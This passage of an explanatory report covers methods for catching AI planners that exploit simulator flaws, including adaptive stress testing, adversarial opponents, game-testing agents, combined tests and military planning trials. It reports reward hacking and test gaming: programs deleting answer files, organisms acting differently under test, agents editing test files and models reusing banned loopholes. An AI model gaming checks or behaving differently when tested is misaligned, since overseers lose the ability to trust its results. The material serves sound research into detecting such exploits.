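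Experience helped, but even the experts did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. The study is about medical images, and US Air Force planning trials are closer to the military case. But a mammogram has a known correct reading, so researchers can measure how often reviewers are wrong. An officer reviewing a battle plan has no such answer to learn from, and may know that the plan won thousands of simulated battles. One precaution is to withhold the score until the officer has written down what could go wrong.

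### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Some researchers have tried to automate the reviewer's sense that something is odd. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposes detectors that compare an unknown policy with a trusted one. The detectors measure the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the same situations, and flag the unknown policy if that distance is large.

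Each detector was rated by how often it gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50%. Results varied with the task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one. The detectors were therefore a baseline for later work and were not ready to be used as a safeguard.

Comparing a planner's policy with a trusted one relies on the weakest assumption of human review, that unusual behaviour is usually wrong. A comparison with a typical human player would flag AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, even though it was a strong move. The comparison can also miss a policy that depends on a flaw but differs from the trusted one only slightly or only once. If two convoy policies make the same choices all day except at the turning for the ford, the average distance between them is tiny, even if that one choice exploits a flaw in the simulator.

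Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing an optimised policy with a base policy, and they later used a related comparison during training. They penalise the planner for moving too far from the base policy, and they found that comparing the situations the two policies reach works better than comparing their actions. This helps with the ford, because a single turn that differs from the base policy puts 20 trucks in the river. The penalty also discourages the planner from finding good plans that lead to new situations.

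### Giving reviewers more to look at

A reviewer who receives only a plan and a score has to guess how the plan earned that score. A replay shows how the plan won, provided that it records the quantities the simulator uses. Film of one of Eurisko's battles would show a ship surviving a hit, but a log entry reading "crew 101, hit, crew 100, no loss of function" would lead almost anyone to ask about the crew rule.

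The replay also has to cover enough of the system to show what produced the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment with GenProg, an evolutionary search that repairs faulty software. GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and saw that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program. A reviewer who studied only one of the other programs could not have found the cause, because nothing in that program's code had changed the scoring.

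The next step is to identify each cause of the win. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment on learning and memory in which simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers changed the poisonous foods every generation so that the animals could not inherit the answer. Some neural networks did very well with almost no connections. They used little of what the animals sensed and barely any information about the food, so learning to recognise poison couldn't explain their success. The researchers then found that food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

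The scores alone would not have revealed this, and the behaviour looked like successful learning. The clue was that the obvious explanation required information the networks weren't using. A reviewer can check a military plan for the same problem. If a battalion always moves just before the enemy's artillery fires, for example, the reviewer should ask how the battalion could have known when to move.

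Explanations can be convincing and still be wrong. Eurisko learned to avoid energy guns, and derived a rule that a weapon that can't hit anything at long range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thinks this is good advice, but says the main problem with energy guns was that ships could carry enough armour to make them harmless. A reviewer who accepted the program's explanation would have expected a longer-range energy gun to be a good purchase.

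To test an explanation, the reviewer can remove one element at a time and run the battle again, much as Eurisko did when it built fleets that followed one design rule and broke the others. Suppose its fleet wins 95% of simulated battles. It might win 90% with 99 people on each ship instead of 101, but only 30% with ordinary armour. The reviewer would then know that the crew trick hardly matters and that the armour deserves most of the attention, because the whole plan is in doubt if the simulator makes armour too cheap or too effective.

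As with simulator flaws, one element of a strategy can hide the effect of another, so the reviewer should also remove some elements together. Eurisko's tiny ship had almost no effect on most battles, because the other 95 ships usually won without it. Removing it would have changed the result only against an opponent strong enough to beat those 95, and then only because the rules also allowed the rest of the fleet to withdraw for repairs.

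## Searching for scenarios in which the plan fails

A reviewer may never think of an opponent strong enough to beat the rest of Eurisko's fleet. In *adversarial scenario generation*, a program searches for such an opponent, or for the weather, breakdowns and starting positions that defeat a plan. Unlike testing with random changes to the simulator, the search uses the results of earlier trials to get closer to a failure.

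Game studios also use automated search to test the simulator itself, sending an agent into a game to find bugs with no particular plan to test. An engineer could do the same before training a planner. The results can be very different from those of a search for scenarios that defeat a plan, because a plan can fail in a perfectly accurate simulator and a badly flawed simulator may contain no scenario that defeats it.

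### Looking for the likeliest failure

Almost any plan fails if enough goes wrong at once, so a list of failures isn't much use without some idea of how likely they are. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. The search controls *disturbances*, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's decision to turn, and needs a probability for each one. It works as follows:

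1. The search chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances by one step.
2. The search receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. This is a penalty, which is larger for rarer events.
3. When the run ends, the search receives a large bonus if the plan failed. Otherwise it loses points for the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failure.
4. The search starts again. It mostly repeats choices that led to high totals, but sometimes tries neglected ones.
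5. After a fixed number of runs, it returns the run with the highest total.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total.

For example, the convoy that uses the tidal ford might normally cross with 15 minutes to spare. The bonus for failure is 100. A traffic jam (probability 0.1) and then a puncture (0.2) make the convoy too late, and score 100 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 = 96.1. Three separate engine failures, each with a probability of 0.05, also make it too late, but score only 91.0. The search returns the jam and the puncture, which are 160 times as likely.

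The bonus must outweigh the penalties. Suppose the jam alone leaves the convoy with one minute to spare, which scores ln 0.1 − 1 = −3.3. Without the bonus, the jam and the puncture together would score −3.9, and the search would rank the near miss higher.

### Testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In September 2018 the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. The researchers had to test the software as a sealed program whose internal state they couldn't see, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers could replay any failure.

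Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a delay of three or five seconds, and the search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each starting position, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs for each. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

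The search steered the aircraft towards each other from positions already likely to lead to a conflict, so these figures aren't collision rates. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters can't be counted as safe either, because the search may have missed a near collision in some of them.

One type of failure came from the design of ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare encounters among three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real weaknesses.

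Other failures were partly due to the simulator. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. The simulator leaves out the earlier alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think such blunders are even rarer than their model predicts. In another encounter, the researchers couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

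They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search for making one system fail while the other succeeded. Of the 27,000 runs the search returned in each direction, 28 had a near collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 had one with TCAS but not ACAS X. A military staff could search in the same way for events that defeat the planner's plan but not the reference plan.

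Engineers still use adaptive stress testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships, where the disturbances include weather, sensor noise and hostile vessels.

### When failures are too rare to guide the search

Adaptive stress testing works best with a miss distance, which shows how close a run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) considered the harder case in which each test gives only a pass or a fail, and nearly all are passes. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions, using records of weaker versions of the agent from earlier in its training. They then drew many starting conditions at random and ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure.

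This search took a median of 5 runs to find a crash by a simulated car, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, the medians were 33 and 110,000. The humanoid had trained for only 300,000 runs, so even random testing for that many runs could have missed the problem. A simpler method, repeating the starts that had caused failures during training, often helped. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed from others.

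A search that concentrates on dangerous starting conditions makes failure look more common than it is, so Uesato and colleagues weight the results to correct for this. Suppose 1% of convoys set out in fog, but the tester makes half of 1,000 test runs foggy. If 100 of the foggy runs fail and none of the others do, each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is 2 in 1,000. Random testing would have included only about ten foggy runs, too few for a reliable estimate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some studies of driving software for reporting failure rates with no evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

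The method relies on weaker versions of an agent failing in related ways. This may not be true of a planner that finds a new strategy late in training, as the hide-and-seek agents did with box surfing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead starts from simulated drives that nearly ended in a crash, which are much more common than crashes, and makes small changes to them.

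### Opponents trained to beat one policy

In a wargame, the most important disturbance is the enemy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed policies for simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against earlier versions of a blocker that was also learning, a method meant to make the runner robust. An ordinary blocker stopped it in 47% of games. A blocker trained against the fixed runner, with less than 3% as much training as the runner, stopped it in 86%.

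The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. The physics was the same in both cases, so the fault was in how the runner reacted to what it observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone didn't cause the falls.

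Training the runner further against this blocker cut the blocker's success rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and produced a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner. A plan's success against one trained opponent is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

DeepMind made such opponents a permanent part of training for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its 2019 paper in *Nature* describes a training league that contained *exploiter agents* alongside the main agents, which were meant to become good all-round players. Some exploiters trained mainly against the current main agents, and others against the whole league, including past versions. An exploiter only had to find a weakness in the agents it faced, not be good at the game in general. The main agents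 also played against the exploiters, so they had to learn to defend the weaknesses the exploiters found.

An exploiter commanding Red could test the Swedish battalion planner. If it were allowed to leave its assigned roads, it would probably soon find a way around any placement of Blue units that wins only because Red never changes route.

### Sending agents to find the bugs

Game studios have reason to automate the search for bugs because testing by hand can be very slow. According to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023), testing the 601 features of *Battlefield V* by hand would have taken about half a million hours.

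Game studios have long used scripted characters for some of their testing, but these usually follow a map of where the designers expect players to walk. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a character with a learning agent at Electronic Arts. They removed the collision surface from one wall of a test arena. The scripted character still walked around the wall, while the learning agent found that it could walk through it. Learning agents also found all five places the team had built to trap players.

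Those agents earned points for approaching a goal, so they had no reason to visit places that didn't help. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded novelty instead. An agent at a spot that the agents had visited N times received

0.5 × (1 − N/500),

so the reward fell to zero by the 500th visit. With 320 agents running at once, the search covered 90% of a map 500 metres square in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas.

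The curious agents also found bugs that nobody had planted. At one corner they could climb a wall that was supposed to require a lift. Elsewhere they got stuck between two objects, and the physics engine threw them into the sky. A planner rewarded for gaining height could have exploited either bug.

However, the 90% refers to places, and a simulator can be wrong about what happens in a place that an agent has visited many times. If agents crossed the convoy's ford one truck at a time, they would cover the whole riverbed without showing that the simulated bed stays hard under twenty trucks. *CA2* (2026) gives the agent information about which functions the game's program is running, which may help it reach rarely used code, but coverage cannot reveal a rule that the programmer never wrote.

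When Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 separate agents in the ordinary way to score on the *NHL 26* goalie, all 20 settled on one of two shots. To find a wider variety of shots, they train agents one after another and give no reward for a shot of the same type within two metres of one already found. Even so, two runs of this method found partly different sets of shots. A new search after a repair may therefore miss an exploit that still works, so they also have a person try the old exploit by hand. A person also has to decide which shots are exploits and which are good hockey.

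Language models can make some of these judgements because they can predict how a game should behave. In *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), a model compared the result of each action with its prediction and tried to reproduce any mismatch before reporting it. The best model found 48% of 124 known bugs in 30 small games. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes a system that outperformed human testers on two commercial games and found four previously unknown bugs.

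In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (November 2026), Maniar and Banatt tested how well language models find bugs in an unpublished role-playing game at Riot Games. They planted one bug in each of 48 sets of quests and gave the models no access to the code. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the planted bugs (65%). Astra also found 11 bugs that hadn't been planted, and a second language model, which could read the code, judged none of Astra's 67 reports to be false. The bugs included unreachable objects and misleading directions, so the test doesn't show how well a model would notice slightly wrong friction in a simulator.

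Language models have an advantage in checking a planner's simulator because their expectations come from outside it. For example, a language model trained on text about riverbeds turning to mud might report that the twentieth truck crossed as easily as the first. A curiosity-driven agent that learned only from the simulator would have no basis for expecting mud.

### The limit of searching inside the same simulator

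A search for failures runs the plan under many different events, but the same simulator computes the consequences each time. In the original convoy simulator, the search could add rain, fog, breakdowns and ambushes, and might find a combination that stops the ford convoy. Even with more time or a cleverer opponent, it could never find the mud, because no event in that simulator softens the riverbed. If the search finds nothing, the ford plan is probably not fragile in the simulated world, but it could still be exploiting the flaw in how the simulator models the riverbed.

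As in the driving studies, the search can also return failures that exist only in the simulator. A search for ways to make LingBot-VA drop its can would probably find the false contacts in PhysX. An engineer who trusted the result might then retrain a sound policy to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both errors by combining many simulated tests with a few on the target system. The program estimates how strongly simulated and real results correlate among similar scenarios. Where the correlation is strong, it gives simulated results heavy weight in choosing what to test next, and where there is none, it relies only on results from the target. It also favours scenarios unlike those it has already tried. On tasks including driving and a four-legged robot, it found up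 to twice as many failures as the alternatives with the same number of target tests. The method cannot be used to prepare for a one-off event such as a single battle, where no target tests are possible.

### Keeping scenarios realistic

Testers can limit the search to plausible events. Adaptive stress testing penalizes improbable disturbances, and Uesato and colleagues draw every starting condition from the distribution the agent will face. Fuchs and colleagues gave their agents only the controls on a game controller, allowed one action every five frames, and smoothed the stick movements, so that any trick the agents found would be possible for a human player.

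Each of these limits relies on a model of what is plausible. The probabilities in the ACAS X tests came largely from radar records of real flights, yet they still overstated how often pilots blunder. Many testers have less evidence. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally decide which features of a driving scenario can vary without consulting crash records. A strict limit can also exclude surprising events that could really happen. A search based on naval battles fought before 1944 would have given kamikaze attacks a probability close to zero.

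Replaying each failure in an independent simulator removes many of the false ones. In the driving study by Sorokin and colleagues, about 70% of the failures found in two simulators also occurred in a third. But replaying only the failures can't uncover a danger that didn't appear in the first simulator. To find such dangers, the side-by-side search that Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X and TCAS could be adapted to run one plan in two simulators and reward the search when the plan succeeds in one and fails in the other. If the second simulator had a soft riverbed, the search would soon find that the ford plan's result depends on how many trucks cross.

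The search can also change the simulator's rules. Gleave and colleagues mention earlier work in which an adversary varies friction or pushes the robot during training, and a mathematical version in which the adversary picks the whole transition model from a permitted set. If U is that set, a plan A receives its worst score,

min J(A; S) over every S in U.

Suppose U contains the original convoy simulator and one in which the riverbed softens. The ford plan delivers 19 trucks in the original and 12 when the riverbed softens, so its score is 12. The highway plan delivers 16 in both, so it wins with a score of 16.

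This works only if someone thinks to include soft riverbeds in U. An army engineer could suggest them, and so could a language model asked which rules about river crossings the simulator might be missing. U can also be too broad to be useful. If it includes a simulator in which both routes are impassable, both plans score zero and the staff can't tell which route to take.

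## Combining the tests and retraining the planner

Each of the four methods misses some flaws, so a team that can run more than one should choose tests that miss different things.

### Which test should catch which flaw

The table compares the methods on five flaws. The entries are inferences from how each flaw and each method works, not measured results.

| Flaw | Changed physics | Independent simulator | Expert review | Scenario search |
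|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical energy gain (Sims's swimmers) | Likely if the time step changes, unlikely if only masses do | Likely, unless it calculates motion the same way | Likely if the speed is absurd, unlikely if the gain is small | Unlikely: the free energy is there in every scenario |
| Numerical overflow (Feldt's landing system) | Unlikely: after small changes the force is still too large to store | Likely, unless it stores the force the same way | Likely if the reviewer sees the brake pressure as well as the score | Possible: some aircraft might produce a force that just fits in memory and scores terribly |
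| Gap in wargame rules (Eurisko's crews of 101) | Possible if someone varies the damage rule | Likely, unless it follows the same rulebook | Possible if a log shows the effect of each hit | Unlikely, unless an opponent can counter the trick |
| Factor missing from the model (mud at the ford) | Unlikely: no setting controls it | Only if its authors included the factor | Likely if the reviewer knows the river | Unlikely: no event in the simulator softens the riverbed |
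| Learned simulator outside its data | Possible: retrained copies of the network may disagree | Likely with a physics engine, unlikely with a network trained on the same recordings | Possible if the reviewer sees how few recordings resemble the plan | Unlikely: the search may stray even further from the data |

Changed physics and scenario search both miss whatever the original simulator leaves out, so the muddy ford plan could pass both tests. A team with time for only two tests should therefore pair one of these with a second simulator or an expert. Scenario search looks weak here because the table leaves out fragile plans.

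Zhou and colleagues' work on the can that flew out of its basket comes closest to a measured row. They placed the can in 300 positions in the basket, with no robot present, and in PhysX it flew out from 91% of them. Making the can ten times heavier, or giving the engine more rounds to resolve each contact, only lowered this to 90%. Limiting the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies to 0.1 metres per second stopped it completely. In MuJoCo, the can flew out from 5% of positions by default, but from 42% when the researchers made the engine remove overlaps faster. A tester would probably have found the flaw by trying MuJoCo's default settings, but not by varying only the mass.

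Human reviewers were also good at spotting this flaw. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 clips of suspected ejections physically implausible, and none of the 20 clips chosen as difficult negatives. But a can shooting out of a basket is easy to recognise as wrong, and the flaw usually hurt the policy, so the result may not apply to a subtle flaw that helps a planner.

### What two passes are worth

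As an invented example, suppose that 20% of a planner's winning plans exploit a simulator flaw, and that a test catches 70% of these exploits but wrongly fails 10% of sound plans. Out of 10,000 winning plans, 2,000 are exploits and 8,000 are sound. The test passes 600 of the exploits and 7,200 of the sound plans, so 600 of the 7,800 plans that pass, or 7.7%, are exploits.

If a second test has the same two rates and misses exploits independently of the first, it passes 30% of the remaining 600 exploits, which leaves 180. If it misses exactly the same exploits as the first, all 600 remain. In both cases, 6,480 sound plans pass both tests if the false alarms are independent.

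Real tests probably fall between these extremes, because some exploits are harder to find than others. Suppose each test catches 95% of the obvious half of the exploits and 45% of the subtle half, which still averages 70%. If the tests' misses are independent within each half, both tests miss the average of 0.05² and 0.55², or about 15% of all exploits, compared with 9% if their misses were fully independent. But if the half that is obvious to one test is subtle to the other, both miss only 0.05 × 0.55, or under 3%.

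| How the misses are related | Exploits that pass both tests | Chance that a plan with two passes is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Each test is strong where the other is weak | 55 | 0.8% |
| Independent | 180 | 2.7% |
| Subtle exploits are hard for both | 305 | 4.5% |
| Both miss the same exploits | 600 | 8.5% |

In the last row, the result after the second test is slightly worse than the 7.7% after one test, because the second test removes some sound plans and no exploits. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses the same problem for software bugs and shows that the value of a combination depends on both how good each technique is and how the techniques' misses are related. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that tests are independent just because different people built them.

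If the team rejects every plan that fails either test, and the tests are independent, it will reject 1,820 exploits and 1,520 sound plans. Nearly half of the rejected plans would have worked, so a failure is a reason to look for the cause before discarding the plan.

### Studies that compare detection methods

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all four methods on the same set of simulator flaws. The closest comparisons cover checks on learned simulators and AI agents that cheat on a scoring system.

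*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch AI agents cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model that judged the finished program, and an alarm for edits to the test files. The agents could see some of the tests, and could cheat by copying in the expected answers or editing the test files. On problems with clear requirements, the two best language-model judges made no known mistakes. The hidden tests rejected a few honest programs that failed on a single case. They also passed three programs that used a shortcut, because the hidden and visible tests came from the same collection, which did not cover enough cases.

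The comparison has only 12 confirmed positive cases, too few to rank the best judges. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only programs that at least one of the three detectors had flagged, so the study would probably not have counted a trick that all three missed.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combined several detectors of reward hacking. Together they reached 80% on F1, a score that balances misses against false alarms. Without the detector for exploitation patterns, the score was still 78.9%, so the others probably caught most of the cases it caught.

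For learned simulators, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* compared several checks on the same 19 versions of one model. Short-range prediction error was a poor way to choose among them, but in secondary results two other checks each led to three versions whose policies walked almost as well as the best. One measured prediction error 368 steps ahead, and the other measured whether changes in the predicted joint angles matched the predicted joint speeds.

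### What retraining leaves behind

The calculation so far treats the planner's winning plans as fixed. In practice, a team that catches an exploit usually changes something and retrains the planner, which then searches among the remaining exploits.

Suppose a simulator has ten flaws, each of which allows a plan that outscores every sound plan, and the team's tests can detect exploits of seven of them. Each time a test catches an exploit, the team repairs that flaw and retrains the planner. After at most seven repairs, a planner that searches well enough will return a plan that exploits one of the other three flaws, passes every test, and fails in the real world. The 2.7% in the table doesn't apply to this plan, because retraining has selected for exploits that the tests miss.

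In the carbon search, a real example, William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for a new low-energy structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that after the search put all the atoms at one point, the physicists changed their energy model to prevent this. The next search also found very low energies, but broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration, so nobody knows how many more repairs the model needed.

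In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) continued the cycle for much longer. They trained a language model to propose strategies under simulated regulations, including airline fare rules and drug patent law, while a second model worked out the consequences and scored them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued. For five sets of regulations, they ran this process for 100 rounds. Most of the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later strategies often used the same mechanism as a banned one while complying with the wording of the ban. When asked to review its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes, so asking a planner to assess its own plan is a weak test.

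The system wrote its bans automatically, and people might have written better ones. Repairs also work better when they remove the cause of an exploit and not just its effect. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the faulty threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 runs on 39 other tasks, compared with 721 before. When they instead limited how fast the engine could separate overlapping bodies, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

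Other repairs have succeeded. Sims's creatures found realistic ways to move after he patched his simulator. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that restricting AI agents' access to files and protecting the scoring process, among other changes, reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. The most effective single change reduced the rate by only 41.5%. Together, the changes stopped most of the tricks the agents were using, but these figures don't measure what further training against the new defences would produce.

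It is also hard to predict which flaw a planner will exploit next. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the trick that came to dominate was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the model was most inclined to use. A team that repairs only the largest known flaw may therefore be surprised by a smaller one that suits its planner better.

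### When training adapts to the test

A team can also leave the flaw in place and train the planner to pass the test that detected it. This is riskier, because the planner may learn to behave differently under test conditions. Charles Ofria encountered this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

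Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

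Deleting the organisms that failed the test was enough to favour those that behaved differently during it, so no organism needed to know about the test. A planner trained against a fixed set of perturbed simulators could likewise learn to behave differently in them. Varying the test makes this harder, and repeating it catches behaviour that appears only sometimes. An organism with a 50% chance of passing one random test has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten if the test is repeated ten times.

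If training reduced a test's detection rate from 70% to 10%, the same as its false-alarm rate, a pass would leave the team's estimate of the chance of an exploit unchanged at 20%.

### Held-out tests and a record of patches

To prevent this, the team can keep some tests out of training. One held-out test may not be enough. Lei and colleagues trained a humanoid policy in Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym, then tested it on one movement in two simulators it had never used. It succeeded every time in Genesis but only 10% of the time in MuJoCo. Adding Genesis to training raised success in MuJoCo to 100%, but Genesis could then no longer serve as an independent test.

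Held-out tests can also leak into training gradually. *Booster Lab* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, checks each finished policy in MuJoCo and Webots before it reaches the hardware. Engineers can use failures in either simulator to adjust the training simulator and then retrain. This is a sensible way to improve a robot, but each adjustment makes the next pass in MuJoCo or Webots weaker evidence. The team therefore needs to save another test for the end, and needs a new one if it retrains the planner after failing that test. The final test should also differ in kind from the earlier ones, because similar tests can have the same gaps, as the hidden and visible programming tests did in *EvilGenie*.

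For each patch, the team should record what the flaw was, how much it added to the score, which test found it and which missed it. This record would eventually provide real detection rates to replace the invented ones above. Those rates would be too high because the record can't include flaws that no test has found. Planting known flaws in a copy of the simulator, as the Riot Games researchers did with bugs, would give a fairer measure, at least for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

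Testers can also use a record of who found which flaws to estimate how many remain. Suppose two testers search the same simulator separately, and one finds 12 flaws while the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second tester found half of the flaws the first tester found, so those 10 are probably about half of all the flaws. The total would then be about 20, of which the testers have found 16. If some flaws are hard for both testers to find, the true total is higher.

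*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a simple rule for when to stop patching. Its developers had a dedicated "hack agent" search the training environments for weaknesses until it could no longer exploit any. The rule depends on the hack agent finding exploits at least as well as the model in training, so the developers also kept auditing for reward hacking throughout training.

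If new exploits keep appearing as fast as before, the simulator probably has many more flaws, and the team should raise its estimate of the chance that the next winning plan is an exploit. Suppose the estimate rises from 20% to 50%. A plan that passes the same two independent tests would then have a 10% chance of being an exploit, compared with 2.7% before.

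## Checking AI-generated plans before real use

The calculations above depend on how often a test catches an exploit and how often it fails a sound plan. A robotics team can estimate both rates by running plans on hardware. Staff who ask a planner for an attack, an evacuation or a new set of regulations usually can't, because they will carry out the plan only once. Enemies, traders and taxpayers, unlike floors and riverbeds, also change their behaviour in response to a plan. Even afterwards, the staff rarely learn much about the planner, because they don't find out how the rejected plan would have gone.

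The flaws differ too. A wargame that looks up losses in a table has no collision code to go wrong, so its most likely flaw is a missing factor, such as weather or the mud at the ford, rather than a bug.

### What each method can still show

The test with changed physics relied on three assumptions: that the changes reach the flaw, that the real world lies within their range, and that a plan that would work also survives them. The first fails when the simulator leaves out a factor, because there is no setting to change. Nobody can check the second, since a staff can't measure an enemy's resolve the way an engineer measures friction. The third is more reliable here than it is for robots. A finely tuned policy can be the right choice for the one machine it was made for, but a staff with a single attempt and uncertain information needs a plan that tolerates a late start or a missing unit. A plan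 that fails when the convoy leaves an hour late is usually worth changing, whether or not it exploits a flaw.

If the planner is a language model that acts through other software, testers can also vary its inputs and tools. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, group the possible mismatches by whether they occur in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions cause, or how they are scored. They propose stress tests for each kind, such as misspelt requests, duplicate tools with misleading names, tools that time out, and hidden fees. They measured only one example, in which the user's request was in Chinese instead of English. GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the details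 in Chinese, which the software could not use. A good plan could fail in the same way if the planner's orders reach a unit in a form it cannot use. These tests cover only the mismatches that testers have thought of.

A military staff can check a plan in an independent simulator without a real trial, and a disagreement between the two models is a useful warning. But the staff may have no real data to show which model to trust. Combat models are also likely to share intelligence estimates and loss tables, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

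Expert review is still useful, mainly because a person may know about a factor that no simulator includes. Its weakness is that experts seldom find out whether they were right. An officer may approve plans for a whole career without seeing one carried out, unlike a geophysicist, who can compare a rock map with a well drilled later.

Searching for scenarios that defeat a plan also remains useful, as long as a person confirms that each scenario could happen. If the search finds an ambush that stops the convoy and an officer agrees that the enemy could lay it, the staff can change the plan without any outcome data. A search that finds nothing shows much less, particularly when the simulated enemy has few options. In one of the scenarios that Chance and colleagues built for their Red commander, the attacking Blue force followed a fixed course of action whatever Red did, so beating it would barely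 test a plan.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments, called DASH, in which software helped people plan military operations. In the second, teams from six companies and one in-house team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the plans were viable.

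The errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives one of Claude's examples, in which a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The weapons and the target were both realistic, so only someone who considered the clouds would have objected. Claude blamed the short development time, which left no room to include every relevant factor. None of the published accounts describes a tool that gained a high score from a simulator's mistake, so these were omissions and not simulator exploitation, but they do show how a missing factor can appear in a military plan.

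The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans contained just as many mistakes. The size of the improvement suggests that one omission had made many plans invalid, as a flaw shared by every plan from the same tool would.

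Henley also reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At roughly 300 solutions per problem, a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. In practice, software would have to use a score to choose the few plans that a person sees, and the best of 300 scores tends to be too high. Faster simulation makes this filtering easier. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for evaluating tactical courses of action, concludes that simulating their outcomes in or near real time is feasible. The plans that pass such a filter will include any that benefit from its errors.

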